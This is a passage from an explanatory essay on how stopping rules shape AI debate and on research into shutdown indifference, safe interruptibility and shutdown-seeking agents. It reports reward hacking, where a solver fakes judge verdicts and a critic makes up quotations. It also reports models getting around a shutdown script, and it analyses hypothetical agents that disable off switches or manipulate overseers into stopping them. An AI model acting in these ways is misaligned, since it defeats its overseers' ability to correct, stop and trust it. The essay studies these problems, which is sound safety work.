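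But a threshold lets debaters influence when the debate ends, which a fixed length does not. Suppose the full evidence on a question is five pieces, three for the true answer and two for the false one. A judge who hears all five decides correctly, whatever the order. If the two misleading pieces come first, the judge with an 80% threshold stops there and gets it wrong. A debater with the weaker case therefore has reason to put its best evidence first, and to prefer claims that convince immediately over claims that would hold up under rebuttal. Debaters might learn this in training without knowing about the threshold, because openings that led to a quick win would have earned more reward.

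### What economists know about stopping the evidence

Economists have studied a similar problem, in which one person controls when the evidence stops and another makes the decision. *A Theory of Influence* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2005), published in 2007 as *Influence through ignorance*, gives the example of a committee chair who can keep a discussion going or call a vote. Everyone sees each piece of evidence as it arrives, so the chair's only advantage is the power to end the discussion.

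The power to end the session can help an expert a lot. Suppose an expert wants a judge to accept an answer, and both initially think it has a 50% chance of being right. The judge accepts once her confidence reaches two thirds. Gathering evidence takes no time or effort, and each piece shifts her confidence only slightly. The expert's best plan is to end the session as soon as her confidence reaches two thirds, and otherwise to continue until the answer is almost certainly wrong.

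If the answer is right, the judge's confidence eventually reaches two thirds, so she always accepts it. Two thirds of the answers she accepts must be right, since that is what her confidence means. Right answers make up 50% of all cases, so she accepts an answer in 75% of cases, and in 25% of cases the answer she accepts is wrong. She therefore accepts half of all wrong answers, although the expert never lied or hid anything. If she controlled when the debate ended, she could continue until she was almost certain and would accept hardly any wrong answers.

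A judge can give this power away even when she formally decides when to stop. If she tells a consultant that she will listen until she is convinced, the session ends only when the consultant has convinced her. Brocas and Carrillo's formula implies that she would do better to give up as readily as she accepts. She accepts half of the wrong answers if she never gives up, but a third if she also stops when her confidence falls to one third. Raising her threshold for acceptance to 80%, while still never giving up, reduces the share from half to a quarter.

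The expert's advantage also shrinks if the judge has another source of information. In Brocas and Carrillo's model, the decision-maker can pay to learn the truth. If this costs her 15% of what she would get from playing safe, an expert who stopped when she was two thirds sure would only prompt her to pay. The expert therefore continues until she is 90% sure, when paying is no longer worthwhile. She never pays, and she accepts a ninth of the wrong answers. According to a USC news release on the published paper, competition between sources can eliminate the expert's advantage. In a debate, the opponent is a second source that the judge can consult with little effort, which may partly explain why human debate did better than consultancy.

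People who can stop early don't always stop too soon. Brocas and Carrillo, with Thomas Palfrey, ran a laboratory test in which two adversaries could each pay for public evidence to sway a decision-maker. According to *Information gatekeepers*, participants mostly behaved as the theory predicts, and when they erred, they bought too much evidence more often than too little (39% against 8%). However, these participants were advocates, while the hasty judges in the debates had to make the decision themselves.

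#### When evidence costs the expert something

Demanding more evidence may backfire if the expert has to pay for it. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a drug company that pays for trials and a regulator that decides whether to approve the drug. Suppose approving a good drug is worth 1 to the regulator and approving a bad one is worth −2. The regulator is then willing to approve once it is two-thirds confident that the drug is good. If the company can make a single take-it-or-leave-it request, it stops its research at that point. Approval is then worth 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2 = 0 to the regulator, which is no better than rejecting every drug.

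If the regulator can wait for more research, it sets a higher standard. The company then needs stronger evidence to win approval, so it abandons research sooner after bad results, and some good drugs are never approved. Henry and Ottaviani prove that the regulator does better still by committing in advance to a somewhat lower standard than it would otherwise set, because the company then continues its research for longer.

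Debaters in the experiment couldn't walk away, and they lost no points for speaking. If they had lost points for each round the judge demanded, a debater with a good case but a poor start might have given up on it, as the company gives up on a good drug. This is another argument for penalizing only the judge for length.

The listener's effort also matters. *Keeping the Listener Engaged* (2020) points out that if the expert in Henry and Ottaviani's model could stop at the minimum, listening took effort, and the listener could decide at any time, the listener would decide immediately, without hearing anything. The expert's evidence would bring the listener only to the point of indifference, so it would not be worth the effort of listening. The human consultancies look somewhat similar. The average judge scored −1.24 but would have scored −1 by reporting 50% at the start and leaving. The reason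 is partly different, since many of those judges were confidently wrong.

### Debates with a fixed number of turns

If everyone knows the length in advance, neither debater can gain by influencing it. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had language models debate for exactly three rounds about stories from the same collection. They fixed the length partly because judges in the earlier experiment had often stopped too soon. Three rounds also let each debater criticize the other in the second round and defend itself in the third.

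Human judges were right 88% of the time in these debates and 78% in consultancy, the same gap of ten percentage points as in the judge-ended sessions. But the experts were now models, and the judges and questions were different too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of fixing the length.

Khan and colleagues also varied the number of rounds, up to six, with models as judges. In longer debates, the strongest judge stayed about as accurate, while a weaker one, GPT-3.5-Turbo, got clearly worse after two rounds. This differs from what the example with independent evidence predicts, and suggests that later rounds added more persuasion than information, or more text than the weaker judge could handle. Consultancy did improve with length, because consultants with the wrong answer became less persuasive as the questioning went on.

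In two earlier experiments by Alicia Parrish and colleagues, people debated for only one or two turns, and judges were no more accurate than without the debate. Michael and colleagues think this was partly because those debaters hardly had to defend their claims, whereas debaters in an open-ended debate could always face another round. But the earlier judges could also skim the story for 90 seconds, so they may have paid less attention to the arguments.

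#### An extra turn during training

The people and models in these experiments did not learn from reward over many episodes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did train a model through debate, using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model supplies the reward. One copy of the model solved mathematics problems and another criticized the solution. A weaker model, which was not updated during training, judged whether the final answer was right. If the solver received a reward of r, the critic received 1 − r.

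Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge by inserting comments that looked like the judge's verdict. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. A model trained on verified answers reached 77.3%.

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. They compared debates of three fixed lengths: a solution alone, a solution and a critique, and a solution, a critique and a reply from the solver. With each added turn, the judge stayed more reliable and the solver became more accurate. With the reply, the solver trained by the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the one trained by the standard judge without the reply. Preliminary experiments with the standard judge showed no benefit from the reply.

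The transcripts suggest why the solver's extra turn improved the weakened judge's verdicts. When the judge heard only a solution and a critique, the critic had the last word and learned to bluff, making up quotations and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the question. Once the solver could reply, the judge seemed to pay more attention to the mathematics. But the arguments didn't become more honest, as the critic kept bluffing and the solver answered with bold type, capital letters and accusations.

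A weaker judge did worse with more rounds in Khan and colleagues' experiment, but better with one extra turn in Kenton and colleagues'. The tasks differed, and only Kenton and colleagues trained their debaters, but what the extra turns contained may matter too. The solver's extra turn answered a critique that would otherwise have gone unchallenged, while a fifth or sixth round about a story may only repeat old points. Speech length also mattered, because the judge favoured long answers. With no word limit, the critic won on almost every problem, so Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words.

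Neither study can show whether training teaches a debater to get the judge to end the debate sooner, because the number of turns was fixed. A test would need trained debaters and a judge who was free to end the debate. It could compare how long debates last and how often the judge errs before and after training.

### Rules that delay the verdict

Michael and colleagues suggest, but did not test, making judges wait at least one more round after the first round and after any change of mind. In their human debates, this rule could have affected the eight hasty mistakes. Correcting all eight would have raised accuracy from 84% to about 90%, but this is an upper limit because some of those judges may have erred for other reasons.

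In the worked example, adding a second round doesn't by itself reduce the judge's errors. The two rounds disagree 42% of the time, and if she then guesses, she still errs in 30% of all cases (9% when both rounds point to the wrong answer and 21% when she guesses wrong). If she instead asks for a third round whenever the first two disagree, her error rate falls to 21.6%. This is the same rate as with three rounds every time, but she hears only 2.4 rounds on average. The rule therefore depends on a judge who is willing to continue when the second round has made her less sure.

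Making the judge wait after she changes her mind should also affect how debaters argue, because the opponent always gets to answer a surprising claim that wins her over. The judge in the debate about the Soviet spy waited voluntarily. She changed sides after the second round, asked for more evidence and became nearly certain after the third.

A minimum length is a blunter rule. The fixed three-round debates come closest to testing it, but three rounds was also their maximum, and no group in those experiments could stop earlier. A minimum of three rounds would have ruled out all the verdicts after a single round. But if judges usually stopped at the minimum, debaters would soon learn which speech was likely to be the last and could save their least defensible claim for it.

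Random continuation removes that certainty by sometimes making the judge hear another round after she asks to stop. None of these studies tested random continuation, but Michael and colleagues recommend that debaters always have reason to argue as if another turn might follow.

The debaters' scoring rule gives an idea of how often the extra round would have to happen. Suppose a lie raises the judge's probability for the false answer from 50% to 80%, which adds 0.68 to the liar's score. If the opponent gets to refute it, the probability drops to 10%, which is 2.32 below where it started. With a chance c of another round, the lie pays only if

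(1 − c) × 0.68 > c × 2.32,

so a c of about 23% is enough to deter it. If every request to stop had a 25% chance of leading to another round, sessions would be only a third of a round longer on average.

The result depends on how the judge treats an exposed lie. If a refutation reduced the probability only to 30%, c would have to be about 48%. Michael and colleagues found that judges usually turned strongly against a debater caught in an obvious lie, which favours the lower figure. But if the opponent refuted the lie only half the time, c would have to be 45% even with the harsher judge.

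Each of these rules can make a judge wait, but she may still not pay attention. In nine of the 24 debates where the judge decided wrongly, she had overlooked a clear argument that the honest debater had already made.

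## Can an agent be made indifferent to being stopped, or safely made to want it?

Rules that delay a verdict make it harder for a debater to benefit from an early stop, but a debater with a weak case would still prefer one. Some researchers have tried to remove such preferences, so that an agent does nothing to hasten or delay a stop. Others propose giving an agent the goal of being stopped and making useful work the easiest way to achieve that goal. Nearly all of these proposals are theoretical, and most concern shutting down an AI system permanently rather than ending one training episode.

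### Paying the agent what it loses

By the stop-probability formula, an agent gains nothing by hastening or delaying a stop if the payoff at the stop, G, equals the discounted continuation value, γV. An overseer could therefore pay the agent γV whenever she stops it. If the drafting assistant could still expect 2 points when the reviewer closes the session, the charity would give it 2 points for the closure. (Truncation does the same thing inside the learning algorithm, without anyone paying a reward.)

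This idea is known as utility indifference and comes from Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which Armstrong co-wrote, analyses it for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent acts once, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The agent gets its normal score unless the button is pressed, in which case it gets a score for shutting down.

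Suppose the agent's normal score is 10 and there is a 50% chance that the programmers press the shutdown button. The agent can talk them out of pressing it, which cuts the chance to 10%, or into pressing it, which raises the chance to 90%. Either one lowers its normal score by 1 point. If the agent scores 0 for shutting down, it expects 5 points if it leaves the programmers alone and 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 if it talks them out of pressing. If it scores 20 for shutting down, it expects 15 points if it leaves them alone and 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.9 if it talks them into pressing. Neither kind of manipulation raises its expected score if the shutdown score is between 7.75 and 10.25. The fewer points the agent gives up by manipulating the programmers, the closer the shutdown score has to be to 10 to remove the incentive.

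A fixed payoff soon becomes wrong, because an agent that has a stroke of luck halfway through has more to lose from a shutdown. Soares and colleagues therefore add a correction to the payoff:

correction = expected normal score without a press − expected shutdown payoff after a press.

The agent then expects the same total whether or not the programmers press the button. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent won't give up any of its normal score to change the chance of a press. Until the programmers decide, it behaves exactly as if it were certain that nobody would press the button.

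This correction can backfire by giving the agent a reason to get the button pressed. In one example, the agent scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so its expected score is 5 if it only watches. The agent could also build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected score without a press is 10. The correction gives the agent that same 10 after tails, so it builds the arm. An agent that can't reach the button might instead commit itself to doing damage whenever it has bad luck, so that the programmers press the button.

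The agent gains from choosing the arm because the compensation is an average over the cases in which nobody pressed the button. Soares and colleagues suggest that the agent might instead reason about what would have happened without the press. A learner that bootstraps from the situation at the stop does something close to this. It has already observed tails, so if its estimate is accurate, it adds only the low value of continuing from there, and the agent gains nothing from choosing the arm.

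Soares and colleagues consider a second problem harder to fix. Suppose the agent writes software to run heavy machinery on a building site. It could make the machinery halt safely when someone presses the button, but it won't spend any effort on this, because the correction makes up for any shutdown payoff lost in a bad shutdown. Similarly, a fully compensated drafting assistant would have no reason to keep its draft usable in case the reviewer closed the session.

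### Which algorithms ignore interruptions

Some learning algorithms are indifferent to certain kinds of interruption without compensation. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates the problem interruptions can cause with a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to shut the robot down outside and carry it in, so it gets no reward. A trip outside then yields 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners still want the boxes brought in.

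Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour, during which the overseer chooses its actions. They call an algorithm safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, it eventually learns what would be best if nobody interrupted it again.

Two standard algorithms differ in this respect. Both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in situation s. After a step that earns r and leads to situation s′, Q-learning moves its estimate toward

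r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) for any action a′),

while the other algorithm, Sarsa, moves its estimate toward

r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next.

If the overseer forces the next action, Sarsa includes the value of that forced action in its estimate. Q-learning instead uses the value of the highest-valued action, whether or not the overseer allows it.

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.5 and a robot can earn 0.9 per step by staying in one room, or 1 per step by following a route through a second room. Staying is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8 and the route is worth 2. But in the second room, an overseer interrupts at least half the time and forces an action that earns nothing, which lowers the value of the route to at most 1.75. So Sarsa learns to avoid the second room, while Q-learning keeps choosing the route. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is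 safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the overseer forced.

The proof requires the agent to keep trying every action in every situation, which it can't do if the overseer always steps in at the same point. Some interruptions must therefore fail to take effect, though the share that fail can shrink over time. Under one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong allow, an interruption at step t fails with probability c/log t, where c is at most 1. If c is 1, about 7% of interruptions still fail after a million steps. That may be acceptable for a robot in the rain, but hardly for one about to hit someone. A smaller c makes failures rarer but slows learning.

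Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend the analysis to every way of overriding an agent. Their model, the modified-action Markov decision process, adds a rule to the standard description of a reinforcement-learning task. The rule gives the probability that each action actually happens, based on the situation and the agent's policy. It can describe an overseer who blocks certain actions, an overseer who inspects the whole policy before letting the agent proceed, or a worn-out motor.

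An agent can get around overrides by moving into situations where they are less likely, for instance by disabling an off switch. It can also adjust what it is doing now so as not to trigger one, for instance by appearing harmless to an overseer who inspects it. Langlois and Everitt show which algorithms have an incentive to do either:

| Algorithm | What it learns from | Avoids situations with overrides? | Adjusts current behaviour to escape an override? |
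|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategies | Total reward of whole policies | Yes | Yes |
| Sarsa, usual form | The next action that actually happens | Yes | No |
| Sarsa, corrected form | The next action its own policy would choose | No | No |
| Q-learning | The best next action | No | No |

Reinforcement learning doesn't always produce an agent that maximizes the reward it actually receives. For example, an agent trained with Q-learning can keep attempting an action that the overseer blocks every time. Langlois and Everitt see this as an advantage for control, because designers can deliberately train an agent not to account for its overseer's interventions.

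Algorithms that ignore interruptions can also ignore damage to the agent. In one test environment, the agent passes a bottle of whisky that gives a small reward but makes many of its later actions random. The algorithms that left an off switch alone also drank the whisky, and the ones that avoided the whisky disabled the switch. Engineers can sometimes get an agent to avoid the whisky and leave the switch alone by recording drunkenness as a change in the agent's situation, which Q-learning does take into account, and the overseer's intervention as an override.

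Whether a Q-learning agent is indifferent to being stopped therefore depends on how the engineers record the stop. If the overseer takes control temporarily and the episode continues, the intervention doesn't affect what the agent learns to prefer, but if the engineers record a termination, the stop becomes part of the task and the agent learns to seek or avoid it.

Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that adjust the policy directly can easily be made safely interruptible. GRPO, the language-model algorithm from an earlier section, is one such method. It learns from total reward, so it probably behaves more like the evolution strategies in the table unless engineers correct the reward for stopped runs.

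They also left open the case of an interruption announced in advance, such as one at two o'clock every morning. The agent should prepare for the interruption without resisting it, but an agent that acts as though no interruption will come has no reason to prepare.

### No preference between short and long episodes

The philosopher Elliott Thornley defines the shutdown problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Indifference satisfies the second condition only while the agent's compensation for shutting down equals the value of continuing. If continuing becomes even slightly more valuable, the agent again gains by preventing the press.

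Thornley proposes an agent that has preferences only between histories of the same length. Such a drafting assistant would prefer a good three-round session to a poor one. It would have no preference between a three-round session and a five-round one, even if the charity made one of them much better. This lack of preference differs from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two prizes will take whichever one has an extra dollar added to it, while this agent would keep choosing between the two lengths at random. It tries to do as well as possible however long the session turns out to be, and it won't give up anything to change the length.

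Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes experiments in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents this way. Their agents moved around small grids collecting coins, and could lengthen the game by stepping on a button. The researchers measured neutrality as

−Σ P(length) × log₂ P(length),

which, for two possible lengths, is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. They measured usefulness as the number of coins collected, divided by the most that anyone could collect in a game of that length. The agents scored close to the maximum on both.

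Thorstad objects that an agent can be perfectly useful by this measure and still collect far less than it could. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game and two in a long one. An ordinary agent lengthens the game and gets two. A neutral agent lengthens it half the time and averages 1.5, yet the measure rates both agents as perfectly useful. If the long game offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would still lengthen it only half the time and would average 50.5. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

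The objection is strongest where taking more time is a legitimate part of the job. A coding agent that could catch a serious bug by running more tests should run them, and a neutral one might not. The objection is weaker where the agent could gain time only by influencing its overseer, since the charity doesn't want an assistant that tries to get extra rounds. Even then, an assistant that could write the same application in two rounds or five would choose between them at random, so it would sometimes waste the reviewer's time.

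### The case for an agent that seeks its own shutdown

Other researchers would give the agent a strong preference for being shut down. The starting point is a pair of theorems in which Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, analyse an idealized agent that knows exactly how its environment works. The argument has three premises:

- An agent that has ceased to operate receives no more rewards, so its future is worth zero.
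- If every reward is negative, every way of continuing is worth less than zero.
- The agent takes the action with the highest expected value.

So if some action is certain to end the agent's operation, the agent takes it. If rewards can't be negative and continuing has positive value, the same reasoning implies that the agent avoids it. This is the same effect as adding a constant to every step's reward, except that it concerns the end of the agent itself, not just an episode.

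Martin and colleagues suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire. A weak agent couldn't shut itself down, but one that became capable enough would do so instead of improving itself to a dangerous level. This works only if the agent learns how to destroy itself before it learns how to do serious harm. They call the proposal tentative and warn that such an agent would itself be a safety risk, because people would have to give it a reasonably safe way to self-destruct.

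An agent that can switch itself off is also of little use. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) notes that the agent Martin and colleagues describe would shut down immediately instead of doing any work. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) address this problem by putting shutdown out of the agent's reach. Their premise is that shutdown is an easier goal to specify than something like human flourishing. Engineers could define it as the agent's use of computing power falling below some threshold, and could train the agent by rewarding it whenever it presses a shutdown button. They concede that an agent might learn to value pressing the button for its own sake, and then disable the button so that it could keep pressing it.

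The next premise is that an agent whose goal is to shut down can't do anything else once it succeeds. An agent that wants to make a thousand paperclips can never be completely sure it has made them, so it may keep using resources to check, which an agent that has shut down can't do.

The last premise is that people arrange the agent's surroundings so that it can reach shutdown only by doing what they ask or by using an ability they consider dangerous. For example, they could lock the shutdown button in a safe that the agent can't open on its own without hacking it, and offer access in return for completed tasks. An agent that can't hack then completes tasks to earn its shutdown. If it learns to hack, it opens the safe and shuts itself down without using its new ability against people.

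Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, develops the last premise with two nested sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that any worrying ability is enough to escape from it. Just outside it is an off switch, and around both is an outer sandbox that is as strong as possible. The AI's primary goal is to shut down quickly and without side effects, and its secondary goal is to be helpful. Conitzer then sets out what would have to be true for this to guarantee safety. For every dangerous level of ability, there must be a lower level at which:

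- the AI can escape from the inner sandbox;
- people build and finish testing an AI at or above this level, but still below the dangerous one, before they try anything stronger;
- that AI immediately escapes and presses the switch;
- people then stop building stronger AIs.

If all four hold, nobody ever builds a dangerous AI, because a weaker one would already have shut itself down and ended the project. Conitzer considers these assumptions strong and lists ways each could fail. The designers might overlook a dangerous ability, or abilities might jump from harmless to dangerous in one step. An AI told earlier to complete all its objectives might finish its other work before shutting down. The last assumption seems the least likely to hold, because a company whose product keeps switching itself off has a strong reason to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again.

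### Would such an agent manipulate its overseer?

Soares and colleagues raised the main objection to making an agent want to be stopped nearly a decade before Goldstein and Robinson's paper. If the payoff for shutting down is high enough, the agent gains by getting people to press the shutdown button. If it can't press the button itself, it may deliberately do something harmful so that they will.

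Suppose shutdown is worth 10 to the agent and the discount factor γ is 0.99 per step. If its overseers shut it down as a reward for completing a task that takes 100 steps, working is worth 10 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 3.7. If they also shut it down two steps after it starts to misbehave, misbehaving is worth 10 × 0.99² = 9.8. The agent therefore misbehaves, because the overseers' natural reaction is to shut it down, which is what it wants.

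Goldstein and Robinson divide the objection in two. Manipulation could make the agent unsafe, or it could lead people to shut the agent down so often that it is useless. Their main reply is that the design fails safely. They imagine an agent that is supposed to draw cute animals but instead produces disturbing pictures so that someone will turn it off. People turn it off, learn from what happened and build a version that gains less from this trick. The reply works for misbehaviour that is unpleasant but harmless, but not if the quickest way to alarm people is to do serious damage, because people would learn from the damage only after it was done.

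They also suggest punishing misbehaviour with a slow shutdown. The overseers would immediately cut the agent's computing power so far that it could no longer manipulate anyone, but delay the full shutdown. In the example, if the full shutdown came after 150 steps, misbehaving would be worth 10 × 0.99¹⁵⁰ = 2.2, and the agent would do better to work. The delay deters only an agent that discounts the future. With γ at 1, a shutdown is worth 10 whenever it comes, so the overseers would also have to make it less certain.

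A slow shutdown also requires the overseers to recognize the misbehaviour. An agent that convinces them it has finished its task gets the quick shutdown meant for good work, even if the task is only half done. Neither of these replies covers this case, because people can't redesign a system to prevent deception they haven't noticed.

Conitzer replies that an AI able to manipulate people through its text interface should already have escaped the inner sandbox. If it can't escape, the designers have made the sandbox too strong. They could add puzzles about what other people think and feel, which would be easier than manipulating a real person and would open the sandbox when solved. Or they could set up a public website that triggers the shutdown as soon as anyone visits it, since an AI that could manipulate people could presumably persuade someone to click on a link.

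This deals with skilled manipulation if the designers judge the difficulty of the puzzles correctly. It does much less about misbehaviour, which may take no skill. An agent that can't solve any of the puzzles can still write gibberish until somebody turns it off. That agent isn't dangerous, but it's useless, so its operators would be tempted to drop the shutdown goal.

For that case, Goldstein and Robinson suggest that developers could use shutdown-seeking agents only to test their methods and then give the deployed agents other goals. This would avoid the loss of usefulness, but as they note, the deployed agents would no longer have the tripwire. They also argue that critics would have to show that no suitable environment is possible. That seems to demand too much of critics, since the designers of a safety measure would normally have to show that it works.

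### From shutting down a system to ending an episode

An agent in training starts a new episode after each stop, so it can learn to avoid stops even if it has no stake in its own survival, because they cut off reward it could still have collected. Some apparent resistance to shutdown may have the same explanation. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a list of mathematics problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. Three of the models (OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) got around the script and carried on in 88–95% of runs. An explicit instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Thorstad points out that the models had been told to complete a task and had no reason to think the shutdown would do more than interrupt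 it.

The methods for making an agent indifferent carry over to episodes fairly directly. Compensation is easier to get right in training than for a permanent shutdown, because the learner can run thousands of episodes and see what usually follows when nobody stops the agent. Martin and colleagues show that a single agent learning about its own death is in a much worse position, because it has only ever experienced survival and so becomes increasingly confident that its course is safe, even if the risk is real. The methods' weaknesses carry over too, including that an indifferent agent has no reason to leave its work in good order.

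The case for making an agent seek shutdown applies poorly to ending training episodes. The tripwire protects people because an agent that triggers it is gone, but an agent that ends a training episode returns for the next one with the same abilities. Goldstein and Robinson themselves warn that agents seeking only a temporary shutdown might set up defences beforehand so that nobody could permanently disable them while they were off. They also warn that training could accidentally produce an agent that tries to shut down as many times as possible.

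Their reply that the agent fails safely is also weaker in training, because it assumes that people examine each failure before they run the system again. In automated training, the next episode may start within seconds, and if the stop earned the agent a reward, the algorithm has already made the behaviour that led to the stop more likely. An agent that happened to provoke its overseer into stopping it once would do so more and more often, unless somebody noticed and changed the reward.
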